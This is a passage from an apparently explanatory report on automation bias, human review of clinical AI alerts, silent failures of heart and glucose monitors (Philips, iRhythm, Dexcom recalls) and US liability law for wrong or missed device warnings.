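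Time pressure can worsen the mistakes people make when they follow a machine's bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimates. Overall accuracy improved with the AI, but about 7% of the time an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it left the wrong estimates further from the correct percentage. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

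An older experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall in clinical practice.

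### Failing to act when the machine is silent

Silence is harder to study, because a person who does nothing leaves little evidence of why. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, came close to testing it with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. For the first three patients they worked alone. For the rest, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause, and the researchers compared treatment decisions where its scores were mostly wrong:

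| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and leave out more needed ones. When the software withheld its score and showed a message that it "defers to you", unneeded treatments returned to the usual rate, but clinicians still left out more needed ones than usual. They seem to have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. These omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only two points among those who had, so experience may reduce this error.

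This was an online survey, and telling people that a result is missing is different from an alarm failing to sound. The survey also always showed the patients without AI first, and Jabbour and colleagues report a fault in how it selected cases. Still, the result suggests that a monitor should prompt staff to take a reading by hand when it loses its signal, because they may take a missing reading as a sign that the patient is well. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this error "AI omission trust" and applies the term to low risk scores as well as missing alerts.

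Radiology studies have found mixed results. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read each scan before a human reader did. The human readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had flagged 13 of these, but the readers dismissed the flags. The AI also missed the other 32, but this may not have caused the readers to miss them, since those cancers may have been hard to see.

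Experts can also catch what a machine misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with an AI about a fracture. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which they found a fracture that the AI had missed. They saw the X-rays themselves, whereas a reviewer who receives only alerts has nothing to check when the software doesn't send one. Agreement among five experts is also far more reliable than one person's opinion.

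### When dispatchers didn't act on the alert

In the best-known trial of software that advises emergency dispatchers, the dispatchers showed the opposite of automation bias. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. For each call in which the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either displayed an alert on the dispatcher's screen or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician's car immediately.

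The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often dispatchers gave CPR instructions. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a ten-point improvement, but with 90.5% recognition in the control group, even perfect recognition with the alert would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

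In 22 calls, the alert appeared but the dispatcher never recognised the cardiac arrest. The software also flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, so acting on the alerts immediately might have preserved another 2 to 3% of the patient's chance of survival. Blomberg and colleagues think more training might have made dispatchers more willing to follow the alerts.

The dispatchers' reluctance is understandable, because only 17.8% of the alerts were for real arrests. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances at full emergency priority, or 28 for each extra arrest. So when dispatchers judged an alert to be wrong, they were right roughly 28 times out of 29, but overruling the alerts was still a mistake if missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as a needless emergency dispatch.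 With the invented values used earlier, it does 100 times as much. The true ratio here may be lower, because an ambulance might be on its way anyway, at lower priority.

Later studies confirmed that the software detects arrests well, but they didn't test whether dispatchers had become more willing to follow it. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a follow-up study of such a system in use. The system detected 84.5% of arrests, and again about 17% of its alerts were real. When it missed an arrest, the caller had often described the symptoms misleadingly or said the patient was breathing normally, or there was a language barrier. These problems can also mislead dispatchers, so they and the software may miss the same arrests. In another study, software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers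 after a median of 94.

Dispatchers in a Swedish trial were much more willing to follow software. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a random half of cases the screen showed which one had the highest risk score. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, or one equally sick, in 68.3% of cases with the score and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%.

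When the scores were visible, dispatchers followed them 80.9% of the time. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following them would have raised the success rate to 72.2%. The dispatchers overruled the software about 126 times, and as a result made about 26 fewer correct choices than if they had accepted its ranking.

The results probably differed from Copenhagen's partly because the Swedish dispatchers asked for the comparison. It concerned a decision they already had to make, whereas the Copenhagen alerts interrupted dispatchers and were usually wrong. Some Swedish dispatchers seem to have repeated the request when they weren't shown the score. But the benefit was only just statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The trial also covered only patients whom a nurse had already judged low priority, so it doesn't show that dispatchers would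 follow an alert for cardiac arrest.

By August 2026, Lee and colleagues had found only these two randomised trials of AI for dispatch. Other researchers are testing AI on the next step, giving CPR instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* compares CPR instructions based on 12 real emergency calls, far too few to show whether more patients would survive.

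### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A designer automates the routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, which the machine can't handle. The operators then get less practice at the routine work that would have prepared them for those cases. *The Ironies of Automation* (Lock, 2023) applies this argument to monitoring patients at home.

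McFarlane and colleagues cite research from several fields showing that people are poor at staying alert for long periods, which is part of the problem. Suppose a physician reviews 50 recommendations a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The physician will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days, after nearly 17 hours of reading if each takes a minute. The physician also learns from the other 999 that approving is safe.

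Lost practice matters most when the machine stops working. Someone whose pump has adjusted their insulin for years may have to calculate doses by hand if it fails. A nurse who reads only the alerts that software passes on will see fewer ordinary readings, and may become worse at noticing an odd one. Lock gives no measurements of lost skill in monitoring. His company's research suggested that too little trust in these systems is currently more common among clinicians than too much, and the Copenhagen dispatchers apparently trusted theirs too little. That could change as the software improves, because people have less reason to keep checking when they find fewer errors.

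A person can take over from a failed machine only if there is enough time to notice the failure, work out what the machine was doing and choose a treatment. Nobody could do this during ventricular fibrillation, but when an insulin pump returns to its programmed rate, the user usually has time to react. If a designer expects a person to take over, the device therefore needs a fallback that keeps the patient safe until that person is ready.

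### What people know that sensors don't

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before they can say why. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift, and to update the rating if their worry changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift).

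Nurses' worry strongly predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A worry score of 3 or 4 multiplied the odds of a transfer by about 18 (likelihood ratio 17.8), and a score of 4 alone multiplied them by about 40 (likelihood ratio 40.4). Transfers were so rare, at 0.15% of patient-days, that even a score of 4 raised the risk to only 5.8%. But many patients get worse and recover without leaving the ward. Reviewers who didn't know the scores examined 492 occasions when a nurse had suspected deterioration, and agreed with the nurse in 77% of them. They agreed more often with nurses who had over a year's experience than with newer ones (79% against 68%).

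Part of this accuracy may be circular, because a worried nurse calls for help and the team that comes may move the patient to intensive care. Nurses also see the same heart rates and blood pressures as the software, so their worry isn't completely independent evidence.

That overlap determines how much a nurse's opinion adds to an alert. Suppose an alert has a 15% chance of preceding a transfer to intensive care, about the rate for the alerts at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. If the nurse's worry is independent of the alert and has a likelihood ratio of 17.8, the probability rises to 76%. If the nurse is worried only because of the readings that triggered the alert, the probability stays at about 15%. The actual figure is probably between the two. Hospitals can also feed what nurses notice into the software, as in the 74-unit trial that analysed nurses' notes.

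At home, a phone call to the patient can play the same role, as long as the patient is well enough to answer.

### What makes a check worth the delay

If a reviewer approves everything, c and m are both zero. The check then prevents no harm but still delays the response to each real event by L, so it is always worse than no check. To do better, a reviewer needs independent information that helps distinguish real events from false alarms.

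The reviewer also needs enough time to use that information before the delay does more harm than the check prevents. They need the authority to stop a response and, if the software raises no alert, to start one. Their workload has to be small enough for them to examine each case properly. They also need to learn what happened to the patients, or they can't tell whether they are dismissing too many alerts or too few.

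| | Wearer with a cancel button | Nurse with a worklist | Physician approving a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Knows they are awake | Can phone or visit the patient | Often only the record the software used |
| Time | About 35 seconds | Usually hours | Depends on the emergency |
| Authority | Can stop the call | Can call for help, but often can't change treatment | Can change treatment |
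| Load | Very few prompts | From a few alerts a day to hundreds | Grows with the software's output |
| Feedback | Immediate | Rare unless someone arranges it | Often slow or missing |

The wearer is the best of the three at recognising a false loss-of-pulse alert, but a worse judge of what caused a real collapse. Someone who faints and comes round might cancel the call because they feel better or are embarrassed, even if the cause still needs treatment. Mohammad Islam was awake when he heard the sirens, but he had blood clots in his lungs. It would therefore be safer if cancelling the ambulance after a detected fall still led to a phone call or a message to a relative.

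A nurse's check depends heavily on how the service is organised, because a nurse who can't start treatment needs someone who will come. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses called a doctor or another senior clinician for 98% of the patients whose worry score rose to 4, but that clinician came to the bedside for only 43%. Some of the others may have got help by phone or from the response team. Nurses also need controls they can use. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* tested a monitor with 22 intensive care nurses. The button for setting its severity limit was hard to see, so only 45% managed to set the limit.

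Feedback is easier to fix. A monitoring centre could add old alerts whose outcomes are known to nurses' worklists, then tell the nurses the results. The centre would learn how many real events its staff dismiss, and the nurses would see serious cases often enough to stay in practice. The extra alerts would add to their workload, and the centre must make sure that nobody sends an ambulance in response to an old alert.

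The physician has the most authority but often the least independent information. Reading the software's explanation doesn't solve this, since the explanation draws on the same record and may repeat its errors. The two physicians who reviewed Sentinel's highest ratings had this problem. Asking physicians to record their own opinion first may help, although in the radiography experiment some people who answered before seeing the AI's answer still switched to a wrong one. It is better to give the physician a source the software lacks, such as a conversation with the patient.

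Disagreeing with the machine also has to be easy. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If physicians can approve a dose with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they will approve some bad doses for that reason alone.

Most evaluations don't test whether a reviewer could stop a harmful action in time. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found that in several studies nurses and other experts rated an AI's output only after the AI had finished. A more realistic test would plant errors in a simulated shift with the usual workload and interruptions, and count the harmful actions the reviewer stopped before they reached the patient.

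## How warnings are missed

Careful checking cannot help if an alert never arrives. A warning passes through a sensor, a transmission link, software, often a reviewer, and finally the person who has to act. If each of these five steps passes on 99% of real warnings and the steps fail independently, about 95% of real warnings get through. Making any one step perfect would raise that only to 96%.

A sensor fault is especially hard to notice because everything after the sensor works normally. The Abbott glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings could cause wrong insulin doses and also hide an event. If someone's glucose is dangerously high but the sensor shows a normal level, the high-glucose alarm will not sound. The FDA warns that falsely low readings may lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin, either of which would raise an already high level further. By January 7,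 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries, up from 736 in November.

### Heart events that no technician saw

Philips runs a monitoring service in the United States for people with suspected heart rhythm problems. The patient wears a recorder at home, software analyses the recording, and cardiology technicians review the events and decide which to report to the patient's doctor. The service isn't meant for people with potentially life-threatening arrhythmias who need monitoring in hospital.

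From July 2022 to July 2024, the software failed to send some events to the technicians. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the missed events included ventricular tachycardia, atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and heart block, in which signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones. Some met the criteria for notifying a doctor, but no doctor was notified. The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two deaths related to the fault, and it put the recall in its most serious class.

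The fault occurred because someone had disabled a step called "Secondary Analysis" in the settings, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The recall covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the step apparently stayed off through several updates.

The technicians could not have caught these events, however carefully they worked, because they reviewed only what the software sent them. The missed events created no backlog for anyone to notice, and a shorter worklist looks the same as one from a day with fewer events. If Philips had audited its technicians' decisions, it could have found them all correct even though these events were missed.

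The doctors had no better chance of noticing, because a patient whose arrhythmias the software had dropped looked the same to them as a patient who had none.

The FDA lists the cause as "use error". The user was presumably someone at the monitoring service, not a nurse or patient, since the recall record mentions only one copy of the software. Neither the FDA nor Philips has said who turned the step off or why. The label is incomplete, because software that lets one setting divert patients' heart recordings for two years without any visible sign also has a design problem.

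It is hard to say how much harm the fault did. The recall record lists about 130,000 units, probably patients or prescriptions, across 41,282 customers. On that basis, fewer than one in 1,000 had a reported injury. But to report an injury, someone has to connect it with a call that never came, and most people would have no reason to. On the other hand, a timely call might not have prevented every death "related to" the fault.

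Philips (2025) says it found the problem proactively and the service is working normally again. It wrote to doctors on December 18, 2024, 29 months after the first affected recordings, and offered to reprocess them. Each practice has to log in to a website, look through its list of patients and choose whether Philips should reprocess the recordings of all, some or none of them. Philips doesn't contact patients. If reprocessing reveals an event that would have been urgent at the time, the event appears in a summary report on the website, but Philips doesn't make the usual call to the practice.

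A practice that overlooked the letter could miss the same warning again. An episode of tachycardia from 2022 is no longer an emergency, but it could still show that the patient needs treatment, perhaps even an ICD, so a report may not be enough. Reprocessing every recording unless a practice objected would have been safer, because the recordings would then have been reprocessed even if the practice overlooked the letter.

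### A patch that stopped sending

The Zio AT, made by the Californian company iRhythm, is a chest patch that records a patient's heartbeat continuously for up to 14 days. When it detects an arrhythmia, or when the wearer presses a button because of a symptom, it sends part of the recording through a small wireless transmitter to a monitoring centre. Technicians there prepare a report for the doctor.

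Each patch could send at most 100 events that the patient triggered and 500 that the patch detected. Once it reached either limit, it kept recording but stopped sending events of that kind. The doctor learned about any further ones only from the final report, after the patient had returned the patch.

A limit of 500 events in 14 days allows about 36 a day, which is plenty for most people. But iRhythm's *Clinical Reference Manual* now says that the patch sends up to four recordings an hour for each type of arrhythmia. If each recording counts towards the limit, a patient with one persistent arrhythmia could reach it in just over five days, and a patient with two could reach it in under three. The patch would then stop sending recordings soonest for the patients who have the most arrhythmia.

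The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) states that the labelling didn't tell doctors the limits existed. When a patch was close to a limit, a small alert appeared on the report, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. Patients got no signal. Their leaflet said that the patch and transmitter didn't flash or make noise when working normally, so a patch that had stopped sending looked the same as a working one.

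The FDA had cleared the system for non-critical patients who didn't need real-time monitoring. But iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients" and said it could notify doctors "immediately". This marketing encouraged doctors to choose the patch for patients who were more likely to reach the limit and more likely to be harmed when they did.

FDA inspection findings (2022) list 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough to report to a doctor straight away but went unreported because of the limit. Two of the patients died. One had ventricular tachycardia and then fibrillation before the heart stopped. The doctor had asked to be told of such events immediately but heard about them eight days later. The other patient had complete heart block before the heart stopped. In a separate complaint, a patient was in ventricular tachycardia for 32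 minutes and lost consciousness, and the report arrived a week later.

The inspectors called the patch a contributing factor in the first death, though inspection findings aren't the FDA's final decision. Notice of the fatal rhythm would probably have come too late anyway, because ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes and iRhythm's manual gives a median of 53 minutes from an event to the doctor's report. Notice of earlier events may have mattered more. A patient who has used up 500 transmissions has probably had many arrhythmias already, and a doctor who kept hearing about new or worsening ones might have sent the patient to hospital.

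iRhythm learned of both deaths on October 25, 2021, and had 30 days to report them to the FDA. The reports arrived 11 and 13 months later. After the inspection, the company went back through 999,328 complaints and filed 13 reports, and the FDA thought it should have filed at least two more.

When the FDA objected to the limit, iRhythm replied that it was a "design limitation and not a nonconformance", and that it would add no visual cues. The company also said it told doctors when a patch was nearing the limit and offered a replacement. The FDA answered that the limit was a fault because patches were supposed to reach it only rarely but were reaching it more often than expected. The FDA has the better argument, because a doctor can't plan around a limit that isn't in the instructions, even if the designer had a good reason for it, such as saving battery power.

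Some recordings reached iRhythm, but no one could read them. If a clinic activated a patch before completing the patient's registration, the data stayed unread on the company's servers. iRhythm had known about this since 2017. The inspectors reviewed 39 such cases in which doctors had requested immediate notice of dangerous arrhythmias, and found that iRhythm was withholding some reports until it had billing or insurance details. The company said that Medicare billing requirements made registration necessary, but a centre can review a heart trace before the insurance is sorted out.

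RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022) records that iRhythm began correcting the labelling on both problems in September 2022. The FDA (2024) later cleared a modified patch, again only for non-critical patients and without clinical testing. iRhythm (2024) said the changes would be available in 2025.

The limits are still 100 and 500, but the manual now states them as a warning. When a patch reaches either limit, its light flashes orange three times, pauses and repeats. Staff contact the doctor and the patient as the patch nears the limit, and send another patch. The manual still warns of delays if registration is incomplete, but it also says the centre will process and report serious arrhythmias while staff seek the missing details.

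These are real improvements, but iRhythm acknowledges in its software instructions that unless the patient gets a new patch promptly, the old one will record events for a time without sending them. At four events an hour, a warning after 450 events would leave about 12 hours to deliver and fit the replacement.

### Glucose alarms that didn't sound

Usually no technician watches the readings from a glucose monitor, so the alarm has to reach the wearer or a relative in the next room. Whether they hear it may depend on a small loudspeaker.

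In June 2025, Dexcom told customers that the speakers in some of its handheld glucose receivers could fail, so that no alarm would sound when their glucose was dangerously low or high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* reports at least 56 injuries and no deaths. It advises users to test the speaker every time they charge the receiver, but adds that a working speaker may later fail without warning.

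Software errors can also silence alarms. Consumer Recalls USA's *Dexcom, Inc. recalls Dexcom G6, Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* describes a rare error in which the receiver withholds an alarm until the next one is due, then sounds the old alarm instead of the new one. The receiver stays one alarm behind until someone resets it. If the first alarm was for low glucose and the second for high, the wearer would get the low alarm hours late, when their glucose was high and needed the opposite treatment. Eating sugar in response would raise it further, leaving the wearer worse off than if no alarm had sounded.

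Dexcom also had to correct its G7 and ONE+ phone apps, which could fail to display a "Sensor Failed" alert when the transmitter on the sensor broke down. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* reports no injuries, but rates the problem in the most serious class because users might not realise they had stopped getting readings and alarms. Lost connections can have a similar effect. Abbott's Lingo app was recalled on December 2, 2026, partly because the sensor could lose its connection to the app and not reconnect, according to Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026).

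Sometimes the medical device works but the phone suppresses the alarm. The FDA has received reports from people who thought they had set up their alerts correctly but didn't receive or hear them. The cause can be a "do not disturb" setting or an app that goes to sleep after a period without use. Wireless earphones can change the volume or divert sound from the phone's speaker, and an operating system update may not work with the app. The FDA says that missed alerts may have contributed to severe low or high glucose and to deaths. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025) passed on the agency's advice to check alert settings at least once a month.

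That advice is sensible but weak. If a fault starts at a random time and lasts until the next test, it goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between tests, or about 15 days with monthly checks. Someone who charges a receiver every two days and tests it each time would find a dead speaker after one day on average, but could still miss an overnight alarm before then.

### When a silent monitor is worse than none

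A person without a glucose monitor may prick a finger before bed or set an alarm to test at three in the morning. Once they have a monitor, they may reasonably stop doing these checks. If the monitor then fails without an alert, they are left without its protection or the checks they used to do.

There is some evidence that people relax in this way. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians left out more of the needed treatments even when a message told them that the software's score was missing. A patient who gets no message has even less reason to be careful.

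A simple model shows when this makes a monitor harmful overall. Let w be the chance that someone catches an event in time when the monitor is working, n the chance with no monitor, and r the chance when the monitor has silently failed and the patient is relying on it. If a share s of events happen during silent failures, the average chance of catching one is (1 − s)w + sr. The monitor is better than none as long as

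s < (w − n) / (w − r)

Suppose w is 95%, n is 60% and r is 30% (invented values). The monitor is then worth having unless more than 54% of events happen while it is silent. Ordinary faults silence it during far fewer events than that, so most people with a sound reason to wear a monitor should keep it, even though the few whose monitors fail are worse off than if they had never had one.

The break-even point is lower when the monitor replaces closer observation. If a high-risk heart patient wearing a patch at home would otherwise be under observation in hospital, the chance of catching an event without the patch might be 90%, and the break-even point falls to about 8%. This is why it mattered so much that iRhythm advertised its patch for high-risk patients.

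Measuring s in events rather than days also matters. Suppose 3% of patients reach a transmission limit halfway through their two weeks. The monitor is then silent for only 1.5% of total wear time. But if those patients have 30% of the serious events, and half of these come after the limit, s is 15%. The patch would then be a bad substitute for a hospital bed, even though it works 98.5% of the time.

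If the patient knows that the monitor has failed, they can go back to their old precautions, and their chance of catching an event returns to n. Having a monitor that always signals its failures is therefore no worse than having none, provided the precautions are still available. Someone who has run out of finger-prick strips can't go back to testing by hand, so users of glucose sensors need to keep a backup method at home.

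### Making failures visible

A broken device can't be relied on to report its own failure, so something else should detect when it stops transmitting. Usually, the device sends a short message at fixed intervals to confirm that it is working, and the phone or server at the other end raises an alarm if a message doesn't arrive. A phone can also do this by checking whether each glucose reading arrives when due, even if the sensor's transmitter has failed completely.

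Someone must then respond when a monitor stops sending data. iRhythm's system automatically opened a ticket when a transmitter had been out of contact for four or 24 hours, but the company didn't treat these tickets as complaints or assess whether they needed reporting to the FDA. Too many alerts about lost contact would cause alarm fatigue, so a home monitor could first ask the wearer to move closer to the transmitter or press the sensor down, and involve someone else only if that didn't work. How long it should wait depends on the event being monitored. An hour without readings is a long time for someone with unstable glucose overnight, but hardly matters for a daily weight measurement in heart failure.

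Confirming receipt would prevent other losses. The sender should keep an alert open until someone has acknowledged it, because a server can receive an alert and a phone can display it without anyone seeing it. Software at a monitoring centre could also count every incoming event and check that each one has either reached a technician or been closed for a recorded reason. If 1,000 events came in and only 950 had an outcome, staff would know that day that 50 were missing. This count could have exposed the Philips fault within days, as long as the counting software was separate from the step that someone had turned off.

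An alert that nobody acknowledges should go to someone else. If a relative answers 90% of alerts in time and a neighbour would answer 90% of the rest, together they answer 99%. The real figure will be lower if both are asleep at three in the morning, so the last contact should be a service with staff on duty. Each handover also takes time. Waiting ten minutes for a relative is acceptable when a weight reading has gone up, but after a suspected cardiac arrest the system should call everyone at once.

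The same applies when an older person presses a pendant and then doesn't answer the operator's call. They may have pressed it by accident and gone into the garden, or they may be lying on the floor out of reach of the phone. The operator can't tell which, so the alarm should stay open until somebody has spoken to the person or gone to the house. Kaiser's remote nurses similarly follow each hospital alert until the ward has completed every step.

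Finally, the operator of a monitoring service has to test the whole path, from the device to the doctor. The operator can do this by feeding a recorded arrhythmia into a real device and checking that the right doctor gets a call clearly marked as a test. Putting old alerts into a nurse's worklist helps keep the nurse in practice, but it wouldn't have revealed the Philips fault, because those alerts would have entered the path after the disabled step.

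One test isn't enough if the fault affects only some events. If software loses 5% of events at random, 59 tests give a 95% chance of losing at least one, which takes six days at ten tests a day. If it loses only one type of event, such as heart block, thousands of tests with ventricular tachycardia would not reveal the fault, so the test recordings have to cover every rhythm the service is supposed to report. The tests should also be run after each software update and each change to a setting.

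For people at home, the device could do most of the testing. A glucose app could play its real alarm once a day, at an hour the user chooses, and prompt the user to tap the screen. If the user didn't respond, the app could try again and then message a relative. This would take a few seconds a day and would test the phone's volume, its settings and the earphones along with the app. It would also cut the average time a failure goes undetected from 15 days to about 12 hours.

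## Legal liability for wrong responses and missed warnings

If a fault gets past such tests and harms a patient, the patient or their family may sue. Two hypothetical cases show who might have to pay.

In the first case, an ICD shocks a man six times while he is awake and cooking dinner. Its software has classified electrical noise from a cracked lead as ventricular fibrillation, and it delivers the shocks without anyone's approval. The man falls and breaks a hip, and afterwards he is afraid to be alone.

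In the second, a woman's ICD detects at nine in the evening that its lead has failed and sends a red alert to her clinic, which is closed. At five in the morning her heart goes into ventricular fibrillation. The ICD can't deliver a shock, and she dies. A nurse opens the alert at half past nine that morning.

### What a claimant must prove in the United States

Most lawsuits over wrong responses and missed warnings rest on state law and allege negligence, a defective product or both. To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a harm the law compensates. For a clinician, the standard is usually what a reasonably competent member of the same specialty would have done, so the claimant normally needs an expert witness.

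In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the device differed from its intended design, that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. In most states, the maker of an implant has to warn only the physician, who is then responsible for telling the patient.

| Defendant | Shocks nobody approved | Alert nobody read |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The lead or software was defective, or doctors weren't warned of a known fault | A defect delayed or hid the alert, or doctors weren't told of a limit on sending |
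| Monitoring service | Staff overlooked earlier signs of noise on the lead | It had agreed to read alerts at night, or had marketed itself as if it did |
| Hospital | An employee was careless, or nobody was assigned to read alerts | The same, or its arrangements for nights were unreasonable |
| Clinician | The settings or follow-up fell below the specialty's standard | A competent clinician would have read the alert sooner or arranged cover |

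In each case the claimant must also prove that the failure caused the injury. The defendant can argue that the patient was partly at fault, perhaps for ignoring a letter about the faulty lead or leaving the transmitter unplugged. Most states then reduce the damages in proportion to the patient's fault, but a few reject the claim altogether.

### The shocks nobody approved

Nobody could have reviewed the shocks in time, so a claim against the clinician would have to be about earlier decisions. The man might argue that the clinic missed a lead alert the week before, or that his physician left the ICD on outdated settings. The physician could reply that most colleagues do the same, since only 15% of the Italian devices met the criteria for high-rate programming even in 2023.

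Following common practice is not always a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Courts give more weight to custom in medicine than in shipping, but published guidelines would help a claimant show that the custom was out of date.

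Antoun and colleagues report that legal experts expect clinicians to be held responsible for failing to make reasonable checks of an AI's output. They suggest that liability may shift towards the maker when a device acts by itself. Some scholars want makers of autonomous systems to accept liability for harm during intended use and to carry insurance for it.

US law takes almost the opposite approach to ICDs. They go through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which covers a device's design, labelling and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that this approval bars most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Charles Riegel's doctor had inflated a balloon catheter in his coronary artery to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and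 Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery.

A 1976 federal statute bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court decided that the duties enforced through negligence and product liability claims count as state requirements. If a New York jury could make Medtronic pay for a design the FDA had approved, New York would in effect be requiring a different design.

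The *Riegel* ruling doesn't cover every device. Most reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a less demanding process in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance doesn't block state claims, because the process assesses equivalence, not safety. The iRhythm patch is a cleared device, so *Riegel* would not protect its maker. Some automated insulin software falls in a middle group that must meet special FDA rules for that type of product, and its makers can argue that those rules also block state claims.

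Claims that "parallel" federal law also survive, so the man could sue if the maker of his lead had departed from the manufacturing process that the FDA approved. Such claims are hard to bring because the evidence is in the company's files. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, which could fracture and cause ICDs to give needless shocks, much as in the man's case.

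In the *Riegel* opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients who benefited from it. His argument is strong for settings such as how long an ICD waits before it treats. In MADIT-RIT, longer waits greatly reduced needless treatment and probably saved lives, but a patient who faints during the wait can sue, while nobody knows which patients it saved.

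It is much weaker for a fault that appears after approval, such as a lead that cracks after five years. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, quoted a former FDA chief counsel's warning that even thorough regulation may miss a device's problems. She pointed out that Congress had created no federal compensation for the people such devices injure. She had the better argument about these patients. If the man's physician did nothing wrong and the manufacturer is immune, the man has to pay for a broken hip that an approved product caused.

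### The alert nobody read

The woman's clinic had a duty of care because she was its patient. A company that only reads data may have no such relationship with her, but American courts widely accept that someone who voluntarily takes on a service that another person needs for their safety must perform it with reasonable care. Under this rule, the provider is liable if its carelessness increases the danger, or if the other person is harmed because they relied on the service.

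Offering monitoring creates a duty, but mainly to provide the offered service properly. A clinic that promises to read alerts on working days doesn't have to staff the night just because data arrives then. But if it leaves red alerts unread for a week, it has broken its promise, and its patients may be worse off than if they had kept up their earlier precautions.

The clinic's best defence is the heart rhythm societies' guidance that a response to high-priority alerts within one business day is acceptable. A nurse opened this alert about half an hour after the clinic started work. The family would need an expert to testify that a reasonable clinic would have done more, and their best precedent is *T.J. Hooper*. They could argue that forwarding only red alerts to a doctor on call would cost little, since these alerts are rare. That argument will get stronger if other clinics start doing this.

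The family must next prove that the missing call caused the woman's death. Suppose, using invented figures, that a phone call at ten in the evening would have given her a 40% chance of surviving, compared with 5% without it. Of 100 women in her position, 95 would die without the call and 60 would die with it, so the missing call would account for 35 of the 95 deaths, or 37%. Courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not (over 50%), so the family would lose. If the call would have given her a 60% chance, the figure would be 55 out of 95, or 58%, and the family could recover full damages.

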